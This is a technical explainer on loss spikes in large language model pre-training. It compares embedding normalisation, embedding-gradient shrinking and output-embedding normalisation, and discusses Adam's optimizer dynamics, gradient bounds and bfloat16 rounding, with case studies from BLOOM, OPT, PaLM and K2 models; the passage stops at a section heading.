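# Fixes for loss spikes at the embedding layers of large language models: embedding normalisation, gradient shrinking and output-embedding normalisation compared

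## What is a loss spike, and where in a Transformer do these fixes act?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train it on billions or trillions of tokens, split into batches. For each batch they compute the loss, a number that is low when the model assigned high probability to the tokens that came next. They then change the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. Each such change is a training step, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands of them. The loss normally falls quickly at first and then slowly. A loss spike is a sudden, large rise in the loss, from which the run may or may not recover.

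BLOOM, GLM-130B and Baichuan 2 are large language models released in 2022 and 2023, and each model's team published a fix for loss spikes that acts on the token embeddings, the tables of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input and output. The easiest way to see what each fix changes is to follow a single token through the network.

### One token's path

Nearly all large language models are decoder-type Transformers, stacks of similar blocks in which each position can draw only on the text before it. For each incoming token, the model looks up a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers in the input embedding, a table with one row for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. The hidden size $d$ is 12,288 in GLM-130B. The original 2017 Transformer multiplied $x$ by $\sqrt{d}$ to give a scaled embedding. Recent implementations omit this step, as Takase, Kiyono and colleagues point out in *Spike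 No More* (2023).

The vector then enters the first block, which has two sub-layers. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, with two weight matrices and a nonlinear function between them. Neither sub-layer replaces the vector. The block adds each result to what came in, and the path that carries the input past the sub-layer unchanged is the shortcut:

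$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad y = x' + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(x'))$$

LN stands for layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's $d$ entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned gain $g$ and a learned bias $b$ to each entry. Many recent models use a cheaper relative, RMSNorm, which drops the mean and the bias and divides by the root mean square:

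$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2+\epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Apart from its effect, the output does not depend on the length of the input $x$, so doubling $x$ leaves the output unchanged.

The block equations above describe Pre-LN, where normalisation comes before each sub-layer. The shortcut is never normalised, so the embedding keeps its initial scale as it passes through the stack. Post-LN, the original arrangement, normalises after the addition, $x' = \mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{Attn}(x))$, which resets the scale of the shortcut at every sub-layer. Pre-LN became the usual choice because deep stacks train more stably with it. GLM-130B, however, uses a Post-LN variant.

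A Pre-LN model normalises once more after the last block, and the result is the final hidden state $h$. Now comes the second table, the output embedding or head, again with one row $e_i$ per token. The dot product of each row with $h$ is that token's raw score, its logit. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss depends only on the probability of the token $t$ that really came next:

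$$l_i = e_i \cdot h, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(l_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{V}\exp(l_j)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p_t$$

Some models use the same embedding table at the input and output, which is called weight tying, so any intervention at one end also affects the other. At the input, only the rows for tokens in the batch receive a gradient, while at the output every row does, because the softmax gives every token $i$ some probability $p_i$. The output gradient for row $i$ is $(p_i - y_i)\,h$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 otherwise.

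### How a step changes the weights

Backpropagation runs the path in reverse and yields the gradient $g$, which holds, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. (This $g$ has nothing to do with the gain above; the letter is standard for both.) The gradient norm is the length of this vector, for the whole model or for a single layer. Nearly every large run applies gradient clipping, which shortens the vector when its length exceeds a limit $c$, usually 1.0:

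$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right)$$

Clipping scales the gradients of all layers by the same factor, so one layer with an outsized gradient shrinks the others' gradients too. A fixed limit can also become too loose as gradient norms fall during training. In *ZClip*, Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a run whose typical norm has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2. A gradient of norm 0.9 is then an extreme outlier, but a limit of 1.0 doesn't clip it.

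The optimizer turns the gradient into a change of the weights. Almost all the runs discussed here use AdamW, which keeps two moving averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

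Here $\theta$ is the weight, $\eta_t$ the learning rate at step $t$, and $\lambda$ the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero, a correction that makes no practical difference after the early steps. Common settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. The standard software libraries use this form, but Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, prefer a variant in which the peak learning rate does not multiply the decay term.

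AdamW divides $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$, so a weight with a steady gradient moves by about $\eta$ per step whatever the gradient's size, provided it stays well above $\epsilon$. The step size can depart from $\eta$ when the gradient changes faster than $v$ can follow. If a weight's gradient has been tiny for a long time and then jumps to a much larger, constant value, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is about 1.03 ten steps after the jump with $\beta_2 = 0.95$. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, an older default, it is about 6.5, so the weight moves by more than six times $\eta$ per step.

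Number formats also matter. Mixed precision training does most of the arithmetic of the forward and backward passes in 16 bits and typically keeps a master copy of the weights and the optimizer's averages in 32 bits (FP32). The two common 16-bit formats are FP16 and BF16 (bfloat16). FP16 is more precise but cannot hold a number above 65,504, so large values can overflow. Very small gradients can also round to zero in FP16. To prevent this, users multiply the loss by a large factor before backpropagation and divide the gradients by the same factor afterwards, which is called loss scaling. BF16 covers about the same range as FP32 but is much coarser, with neighbouring numbers between 128 and 256 a full unit apart.

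Large logits are a problem in BF16 because rounding can erase the differences between them. The softmax depends only on these differences, so in exact arithmetic the logits' absolute size would be harmless. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example with eleven logits, one at 128.5 and ten at 128. The first token's probability should be 0.142, but BF16 rounds 128.5 to 128, which lowers the probability to 0.091.

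### Spikes that pass, spikes that ruin a run, and slow divergence

How large a rise counts as a spike is a matter of convention. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, uses a rule that adapts to the noise of the curve. It compares the current loss $y_t$ with the median $m_t$ of a trailing window that spans 1% of the run, in units of the typical deviation inside that window:

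$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and any step with $z_t > 5$ counts as a spike. (The median $m_t$ is not AdamW's average.)

The rule catches very different events. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, applies it to a 375-billion-parameter model and shows two spikes from the same phase of training. In one, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued as before. In the other, the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It had still not recovered when the team abandoned that stretch and resumed from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, some 2,500 steps earlier. On the second attempt, the loss stayed smooth over the same steps.

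*LLM360 K2* (2025), on an earlier 65-billion-parameter model, calls short spikes benign and long ones malignant. Most spikes are benign, it suggests, because they usually come with a large gradient norm, and clipping shrinks the gradient so that the bad steps hardly change the weights. In a spike that lasts more than 100 steps, however, some gradients are small enough to escape clipping, and these damage the model. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, makes the same distinction between narrow and wide spikes and adds that a wide one can push benchmark scores close to chance. In the worst case, training fails outright. Takase and colleagues show a 1.7-billion-parameter model in a standard configuration whose loss spiked several times early on, then exploded at about step 13,000 and never recovered.

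A lagging second average in Adam is one plausible cause of the fast kind of spike. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), a 187-million-parameter model spiked repeatedly at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and less often at lower values, as the calculation above would suggest. But this cannot be the only cause, because the K2-Horizon models spiked at $\beta_2 = 0.95$.

In output logit divergence, by contrast, the logits grow without limit over a long time, and the loss may not show it until late. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced it in a model of only 2.4 million parameters with a high learning rate. The logits drifted to very negative values, and the divergence came towards the end of training. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, call the result a time-bomb. They trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, roughly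 twelve times the amount usually considered optimal for that size. Two runs with different learning rates followed nearly the same loss curve until most of the compute had been used. Then the loss of the run with the higher rate rose and never recovered.

A fix for one of these failures may not affect another. Chen and colleagues took a 162-million-parameter model that had fast spikes and added the learned gains that its RMSNorm layers lacked, keeping everything else equal. Over five matched pairs of runs, the gains substantially reduced the fast spikes. But the time-bombs occurred in models that already had those gains. Skipping the batches that set off a fast spike only postponed the next one. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) similarly reports that filtering out documents with long repeated sequences led to far fewer gradient spikes but did not change the slow growth of the gradient norm. The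 separation is not absolute, since Chen and colleagues found that several measures that hold the logits down also helped against fast spikes, at least in the models without gains.

This matters for reading the evidence, because much of it comes from small models. Spikes at full scale are too expensive to study on purpose, so researchers provoke instability in small models by raising the learning rate, and then summarise the outcome as learning rate sensitivity. Suppose they try $n$ learning rates and end with the losses $L_1, \dots, L_n$, the lowest of which is $L_{\mathrm{best}}$. With $L_{\mathrm{start}}$ for the loss before training, which serves as a cap for runs that blow up, the sensitivity is

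$$\mathrm{LRS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\min(L_k, L_{\mathrm{start}}) \; - \; L_{\mathrm{best}}$$

that is, how far the final loss lies above its best value, averaged over a range of learning rates (typically 0.0003 to 0.3). Lower is better. But Wortsman and colleagues, who introduced the measure, state that they were studying slow divergence and not loss spikes. A run that spikes and recovers may end at a perfectly good loss, and the measure would then miss it.

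### What spikes have cost

The best-known case is PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. Kumar and colleagues report that its developers saw more than 20 spikes, and each time they rewound to an earlier checkpoint and skipped several hundred batches. Batches that had set off a spike did not reliably do so again when replayed, so the developers concluded that spikes come from a rare combination of particular data and a particular optimizer state.

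A spike in K2-Horizon's training fits the same idea but was harder to get past. Near step 199,500 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team repeatedly resumed from the nearest checkpoint, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there. Training got past that point only after the team went back a further 3,500 steps. If the data came in the same order from both checkpoints, the batch alone did not cause the spikes.

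Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts for hardware failures over two months. It gives no total for loss divergences, which were a separate problem. The team handled these by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint, and early in training they also cut the gradient clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried replacing AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent, but training soon stopped making progress. Resetting the loss scaling recovered some runs but not others.

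Kumar and colleagues cite 30 extra days of training and 129.3 megawatt-hours of extra electricity for dealing with loss spikes in the 65-billion-parameter LLM360 K2. Spikes still occur with newer recipes. The K2-Horizon team rolled their largest model back 40 times during pre-training, 35 of them after a spike, even though clipping at 1.0 was on throughout. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens at that run's batch size, compared with 180 billion in OPT's entire training corpus.

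### Where the three fixes act

BLOOM's embedding norm applies layer normalisation to $x$ between the input embedding and the first block, which changes both the vector that enters the shortcut and the gradient that flows back to the embedding. The embedding gradient shrink in *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) acts at the same place but only in the backward pass, where it multiplies the gradient that reaches the input embedding by 0.1. Baichuan 2's NormHead acts at the output embedding, scaling every row $e_i$ to length 1 before the dot product with $h$.

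## Why would the embedding layer make training unstable?

The BLOOM and GLM-130B teams intervened at the input embedding mainly because it worked in their trials. Later research offers two explanations for the instability. Takase and colleagues attribute it to the small values of modern input embeddings, because a normalisation layer magnifies the gradient passing back through it when its input is small. The other explanation, from work on image models, is that the AdamW optimizer's average of squared gradients can lag behind the current gradients at the embedding, which makes the weight updates far too large. Normalising the embeddings should help with the first problem but not necessarily the second.

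### Small embeddings, large gradients

In their preliminary runs, Takase and colleagues saw that loss spikes tended to occur when the gradient norm grew suddenly. They therefore assume that keeping the gradient small prevents spikes, and they look for what could make it large.

During backpropagation, each sub-layer multiplies the gradient by its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In a Pre-LN stack of $N$ blocks, the gradient at the input $x_1$ of the first block therefore obeys

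$$\lVert \nabla_{x_1}\mathcal L\rVert_2 \le \lVert \nabla_{y_N}\mathcal L\rVert_2 \prod_{n=1}^{N} \lVert F_n\rVert_2\,\lVert A_n\rVert_2$$

where $\nabla_{x_1}\mathcal L$ and $\nabla_{y_N}\mathcal L$ are the gradients at the input of the first block and the output of the last, and $A_n$ and $F_n$ are the Jacobians of the attention and feed-forward sub-layers in block $n$, shortcuts included. A feed-forward sub-layer returns $x' + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(x'))$, so the shortcut contributes exactly 1 to the bound on $F_n$, and the rest comes from the Jacobians of the network and of the normalisation in front of it:

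$$\lVert F_n\rVert_2 \le 1 + \lVert J_{\mathrm{FFN}}\rVert_2\,\lVert J_{\mathrm{LN}}\rVert_2$$

Take the normalisation first. For an input $x$ with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and with the learned gain still at its starting value of 1, layer normalisation is just $z = x/\sigma$. But $\sigma$ itself depends on $x$, which adds a second term to the derivative:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x)}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{zz^\top}{d}\right)$$

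Takase and colleagues drop the second term because its entries are tiny when $d$ is large. Their argument is loose, but the result is right. The bracket is a projection that removes the part of a vector along $x$ and leaves the rest unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1 and that of the whole Jacobian is $1/\sigma$. Intuitively, layer normalisation gives every output the same length, so a change of fixed size rotates a short input much more than a long one. RMSNorm has the same Jacobian norm.

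Now the feed-forward network. Without its nonlinear function, it is the matrix product $W_2W_1$. A random Gaussian matrix with $m$ rows, $n$ columns and standard deviation $s$ has a spectral norm of about $s(\sqrt m + \sqrt n)$. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two weight matrices and $d_{\mathrm{ffn}}$ is the inner width, the bound becomes

$$\lVert F_n\rVert_2 \le 1 + \frac{C\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma}, \qquad C = \left(\sqrt d + \sqrt{d_{\mathrm{ffn}}}\right)^2$$

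Attention obeys a bound of the same form, with the standard deviation of its output matrix in place of $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ and a different constant.

The fraction stays small under two conditions, which Takase and colleagues call small sub-layers and large shortcut. The usual initialisation meets the first condition by drawing all weights with standard deviation $\sqrt{2/(5d)}$ and then dividing the last matrix of each sub-layer by $\sqrt{2N}$. But it draws the embeddings with the same small standard deviation, so the shortcut starts out small. The original Transformer avoided this by multiplying the embeddings by $\sqrt d$. Applying layer normalisation to the embeddings also avoids it.

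### The bound in a model of 1.7 billion parameters

One of the models in *Spike No More* has a hidden size of 2,304, a feed-forward size of 9,216 and 24 layers. The square roots of the two sizes are 48 and 96, so $C = 144^2 = 20{,}736$. The initialisation gives $\sigma_1 = 0.0132$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.0132/\sqrt{48} = 0.0019$. The embeddings also start at 0.0132, and at the first block the bound is

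$$1 + \frac{0.0132 \times 0.0019 \times 20{,}736}{0.0132} \approx 40.4$$

Multiplying the embeddings by $\sqrt{2304} = 48$ raises $\sigma$ to 0.63 and lowers the bound to 1.82. Normalising them to a standard deviation of 1 lowers the bound to 1.52.

These figures are based on a shortcut containing only the embedding, but the output of the first attention sub-layer is added to it before the feed-forward network. This addition matters mainly at early positions, because an untrained attention layer averages almost evenly over all positions so far, and an average of many random vectors is small. By the formula of Takase and colleagues, the attention output here has a standard deviation of about $0.058/\sqrt k$ at position $k$. At position 2,048 that is 0.0013, which hardly changes the bound. At the first position it is 0.058, well above the embedding's 0.013, and the bound falls to about 10.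 Long sequences therefore contain more positions with a small shortcut, which fits Takase and colleagues' observation that a 350-million-parameter model spiked at sequence lengths of 1,024 and 2,048 but not at shorter ones.

The problem grows with the width of the model. When the feed-forward size is four times the hidden size, as it is here, the bound exceeds 1 by $5.7\sqrt{d/2N}$. The bound is about 27 for the paper's 350-million-parameter model and about 46 for its 13-billion-parameter model. Scaling the embeddings cancels the factor $\sqrt d$, so the bound no longer depends on width.

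The size of the embeddings matters mostly for the gradient that passes back through the first block. Under the same assumptions, the output of the first feed-forward network has a standard deviation of about 0.12, nine times that of the embedding. Once the shortcut includes this output, the bound falls to about 5.5 at the second block.

### How much does the bound explain?

This upper bound describes the worst case and is loose. Multiplying the feed-forward bounds of all 24 blocks would allow the gradient to grow several hundred thousand times even with scaled embeddings, yet the scaled model trained without spikes. For a gradient that points in a random direction, which is a more realistic case, the growth factor at the first block is about 8.8 in the unmodified model and 1.02 with scaled embeddings. The unmodified model therefore does magnify the gradient, but by much less than 40 times.

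The bound also applies only to the gradient at the input of the first block, and each of the two remedies adds an operation between that point and the embedding table. Multiplying the embeddings by 48 in the forward pass multiplies their gradient by 48 in the backward pass. A layer normalisation on embeddings with a standard deviation of 0.0132 multiplies it by $1/0.0132$, about 76. Counting only the first feed-forward network and this extra step, the upper bound on the table's gradient at the start of training is about 40 in the unmodified model, 87 with scaled embeddings and 115 with an embedding norm. The remedies do shield the weights of the first attention sub-layer, whose gradients also pass back through that network, but they do not give the table itself a smaller gradient.

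AdamW further weakens the link between gradient size and loss spikes. It divides each gradient by that gradient's recent size, so a gradient that is always 40 times larger barely changes the steps. A sudden jump in gradient size can do harm, and a high bound on the gradient allows such a jump but doesn't predict when it will happen.

A bound at initialisation also doesn't cover a spike at step 10,000, because the weights have changed by then. Takase and colleagues checked that the outputs of the sub-layers stay close to a normal distribution after training, but the sizes of the embeddings can still drift. Weight decay shrank the embeddings of OLMo-0424, the predecessor of OLMo 2. *TIDE* (2026), a study of how Transformers handle rare tokens, reports that the embeddings of rare tokens shrink during training while those of common tokens grow. If so, the factor $1/\sigma$ grows for rare tokens.

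Treating the feed-forward network as linear is a less serious simplification. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, about half the inner units become inactive and the bound in the example falls from 40 to about 26. With SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, it rises to about 44. The bound still depends on $1/\sigma$ in both cases. Assuming Pre-LN limits the argument more, because GLM-130B used a Post-LN variant, to which the derivation does not apply. Its developers did see outsized gradients at the embedding, and the first normalisation layer after the embedding still has a Jacobian of size $1/\sigma$, but the rest of the argument would need a new derivation.

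The arguments above all assume that growth in the gradient causes the spike. The best test of this assumption is in *K2-Horizon*, which modelled the probability that a spike begins at a given step from the gradient norm in the preceding steps. The model controlled for how recently the run had spiked or restarted, and for how often it had spiked recently. Only the gradient norm in the last ten steps clearly predicted a spike. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient norm over those steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase of training and 1.8 in the second. *K2-Horizon* does not count even this rise as a warning, because a rise so close to the onset may already be part of the spike.

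The timing of loss spikes is also inconclusive. In the training run described in *K2-V2*, the great majority came in the first 40% of training, and they were most frequent in the first 20%. Spikes in the gradient norm followed much the same pattern, as the assumption would predict. But the underlying gradient norm drifted upwards until halfway through training, so spikes were most common well before it peaked.

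*SPAM* (2025), which proposes a version of Adam that resets its momentum, tracked the first 1,000 steps of language model training and found gradient spikes together with bumps in the loss. The gradient spikes occurred in every type of layer, most often in the layer normalisations. This gives no reason to suspect the embedding layer more than the others, but it doesn't rule it out as the source, because instability that starts there could spread to other layers within a step or two.

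### When the optimizer's memory is out of date

AdamW's moving average of squared gradients, $v$, lags behind when a weight's gradient suddenly jumps. In 2023, Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues, in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, traced loss spikes to this lag. (Wortsman also led the small-scale study of slow divergence, which is a separate paper.) They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The image half of such a model cuts a picture into square patches, and a single weight matrix, the patch embedding, turns each patch into a vector. It is the counterpart of the input embedding in a language model. For each layer they measured

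$$\mathrm{RMS}_t = \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{g_t^2}{v_t}\right)}$$

with the mean taken over all the weights of the layer. A value near 1 means that $v$ has kept up, and a value well above 1 means that it underestimates the current squared gradients.

They counted an RMS spike when this number reached 2.3, and a loss spike when the loss repeatedly exceeded its running mean by 3.2 running standard deviations within ten steps. They report that 28 of 30 loss spikes in two sizes of model came one to eight steps after an RMS spike in the patch embedding, although their separate counts, 14 of 15 and 13 of 15, add up to 27. About 1% would have followed an RMS spike this closely by chance. When they repeated the analysis with a layer in the middle of the larger model, no loss spike followed an RMS spike.

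This is much closer to a cause than a bound at initialisation is, because it identifies one layer and places the event before the loss spike. Still, an outdated average is not enough to produce a loss spike. The larger model had 76 RMS spikes in the patch embedding and only 15 loss spikes, so most RMS spikes were not followed by a loss spike.

The CLIP models also had a layer normalisation directly after the patch embedding, so the shortcut started at a standard deviation of about 1 whatever the size of the patch vectors. This meets the large-shortcut condition, but the models still spiked. An embedding norm evidently doesn't prevent this kind of spike.

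Lowering $\beta_2$, which controls how long past gradients affect $v$, removed the spikes. This is plausible, since a sudden jump in the gradient increases the step size more than sixfold at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and hardly at all at 0.95. The default CLIP runs had no gradient clipping, and adding it at 1.0 also removed the spikes from the largest model.

Large language models usually train with both protections, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and clipping at 1.0, yet some still spike. K2-Horizon did, and so did the unmodified 13-billion-parameter model of Takase and colleagues. Their model failed to train at the higher of two learning rates, while the version with scaled embeddings trained normally. An outdated second moment probably doesn't explain that failure, but it may have played a part in their experiments with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters, which used $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

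### Do token embeddings suffer from the same lag?

The closest test for token embeddings is in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, which follows a Transformer of about 10 million parameters trained on synthetic reasoning data with $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, the embedding's second moment $v$ shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly $\beta_2$, which means new gradients were adding almost nothing to the average. The value matrices in the attention layers showed the same decay, so the embedding was not the only place in this model where $v$ had stopped tracking the gradient.

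Wortsman and colleagues attribute the spike to a change in the learning signal to which the optimizer has not yet adapted, but the study also shows that the optimizer can produce a spike by itself, even on a loss as simple as $\theta^2/2$. As $\theta$ approaches the minimum, its gradient shrinks, $v$ shrinks with it, and the effective step size $\eta/\sqrt v$ grows. Once the effective step size passes a fixed limit (38 in this example, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$), each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. The gradients are now growing, but $v$ still depends mostly on its past values and keeps shrinking. In one run with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the effective step size crossed the limit at step 782, and $v$ did not start rising until step 845. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, the loss only oscillated gently.

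In the same study's 187-million-parameter language model, gradients in certain layers shrank before a representative spike. This agrees with an earlier finding in much larger models. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) examined four language models of 7 to 546 billion parameters and attributed the spikes to Adam, the one element common to all the large runs known to have spiked. According to the newer study's summary, gradients and second moments in the shallow layers decayed to almost nothing, then rose sharply when a large gradient arrived. One would expect trouble in the shallow layers if the embedding were involved, but neither finding has the step-by-step precision of the CLIP result.

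Token embeddings might seem even more prone to this lag than patch embeddings. Every image patch contributes to the gradient of the whole patch embedding, whereas a row of a token embedding table receives a gradient only when its token is in the batch. *TIDE* estimates that, in training on 200 billion tokens with batches of 16,384, the rarest group of tokens receives about a millionth of the gradient signal that the most common group does.

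AdamW does not leave the absent rows alone in the meantime. As *Stop Jostling* (2026) points out in a study of low-resource languages, the optimizer treats the table as one matrix, so it updates the averages of every row at every step and keeps applying them. Suppose a token has been absent for so long that its $v$ has decayed to nearly zero, and then returns once with gradient $g$. The new $v$ is $(1-\beta_2)g^2$, which makes $g/\sqrt v$ equal to $1/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$, the highest value it can take: 4.5 at $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 31.6 at 0.999. Momentum carries on moving the row after the token has gone. In total, the row moves by

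$$\eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\beta_1/\sqrt{\beta_2}}$$

If Adam's moments for a token's embedding have decayed to near zero, a single gradient $g$ followed by zeros moves a weight by a total of about 5.8 learning rates at $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 32 at 0.999, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, however small $g$ was. For a rare token, the second moment is out of date nearly every time the token appears. This would mostly not show up in the measure that Wortsman and colleagues used, because it averages over the whole layer and the rows for absent tokens contribute zeros.

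It does not follow that rare tokens cause loss spikes. For one thing, large batches leave few tokens rare enough. The gap between two appearances has to exceed the memory of $v$, which is about $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps, or 20 steps at $\beta_2 = 0.95$. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, expresses this as a ratio,

$$\kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{q\,B}$$

where $q$ is the token's frequency and $B$ the number of tokens in a batch, and the trouble becomes serious above $\kappa = 1$. With batches of 4,096 tokens, any token rarer than about one in 80,000 is above that line. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on batches of about 33 million tokens, and there a token would have to be rarer than one in 670 million. That run spiked repeatedly all the same. Kar's own subject is the output layer, where the consequence is a lasting bias: the model gives rare tokens less probability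 than their frequency in the data warrants.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues also provides evidence against a damaged row in the input embedding as the cause. In the fast spikes of a 162-million-parameter model, a small subset of tokens accounted for most of the rise in loss. Masking as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes but slowed learning. The worst prediction was the ending of the word "Commandery", with a loss of 610. Replacing the preceding token with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7, and replacing tokens elsewhere in the context often worked as well. If one row were at fault, changes at other positions should not have helped so often. The researchers found no pattern in the types of token involved and concluded that the instability lies in the state of the parameters and the optimizer. *Every FLOP Counts*, by the developers of the Ling models, similarly attributes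 spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state.

Uneven second moments have a better documented effect at the output embedding. The gradients of all output rows add up to zero at every step, so plain gradient descent would never move the average row. AdamW divides each row's gradient by a different amount, so the updates no longer add up to zero and the average row can drift. This shifts all logits together, and Chen and colleagues identify the resulting 16-bit rounding errors as the cause of slow divergence. This is a reason to intervene at the output embedding, but it has no bearing on the size of the input embeddings.

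Fast spikes may not need an embedding layer. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reproduces one with only two weights and the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2/2$, whose minima lie along a curved valley. The valley's walls are steep at its ends and gentler in the middle. If training starts in a steep part with a learning rate of 0.95, each step overshoots the valley floor, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the weights then settle in a gentler part. The paper lists as an open problem whether spikes in large runs are jumps of this kind, crossings of the optimizer's stability limit, or escapes from one valley into another.

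## What did layer normalisation on the embeddings do for BLOOM, and how much was due to bfloat16?

BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained the 176-billion-parameter multilingual model BLOOM between March and July 2022, and the loss spiked only once. The team's earlier runs with 104 billion parameters had kept diverging. Those runs used FP16, whereas BLOOM used BF16 and applied layer normalisation to its embeddings from the first step. BigScience never trained a model of this size in BF16 without the normalisation, so nobody knows how much it contributed beyond the change in number format. In a smaller model, BigScience found that the normalisation reduced quality.

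### The stable embedding layer

The embedding norm came to BigScience from work on reducing optimizer memory. AdamW's two moving averages take 8 bytes per weight in FP32. *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (Dettmers et al., 2021) stored each average in 8 bits, which cuts the total to 2 bytes. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, and the rounding made training prone to instability. The word embeddings were a major source of this instability, with maximum gradients up to 100 times larger than those of other layers.

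Their explanation is that most software divides the summed gradient by the number of all tokens in the batch, not by the number of times each token occurs. The gradient for one row of the embedding table therefore depends on how often its token occurs in the batch. If a token occurs forty times in one batch and once in the next, and every occurrence contributes the same gradient, the row's gradient drops to a fortieth of its size in one step.

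The stable embedding layer makes three changes to an ordinary embedding table. The initial values come from a uniform distribution (the Xavier scheme), which has fewer extreme values than a normal one. Layer normalisation follows the lookup, before the model adds any position information. And the optimizer keeps the averages for this one table in 32 bits. In a language model with 209 million parameters, the layer helped most where the 8-bit storage was crudest:

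| Storage of AdamW's averages | Unstable runs without the layer | Unstable runs with it | Perplexity without | Perplexity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0% | 0% | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| 8-bit, linear | 90% | 50% | 253.0 | 194.4 |
| 8-bit, dynamic | 10% | 0% | 18.6 | 17.7 |
| 8-bit, dynamic and block-wise | 0% | 0% | 16.8 | 16.4 |

An unstable run diverged or crashed. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and the value shown is the median over the runs that succeeded. Each row pools runs with slightly different optimizer settings. Linear storage spaces the 256 values evenly, while dynamic storage gives small numbers finer steps. Block-wise storage rescales each block of 2,048 numbers separately, so an outlier in one block doesn't affect the others. At 1.3 billion parameters, with dynamic but not block-wise storage, all five runs failed without the layer and four of five failed with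 it.

BLOOM belongs in the first row, because BigScience kept AdamW's averages in 32 bits. No run in that row was unstable, with or without the layer, and the layer's only benefit was a slightly better perplexity. Dettmers and colleagues also tested the norm, the Xavier values and the 32-bit averages separately, on a model of about 200 million parameters with three random seeds each. Perplexity was about 16.8 with neither the norm nor the Xavier values, about 16.6 with one of them, and just under 16.5 with both. Keeping the averages in 32 bits made no difference at this size. They say they did not have enough compute to test how the layer affects stability above one billion parameters, where a single model took roughly 300 GPU days.

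One result from Dettmers and colleagues fits badly with the theory that small embeddings cause the instability. The recipe they wanted to replace draws the embeddings with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$ and multiplies them by $\sqrt d$. The entries of this scaled embedding therefore have a variance of 1 at the start of training. They still saw some instability with it under 8-bit averages, so the new layer must have corrected something other than short embedding vectors in that case.

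### The operation and its price

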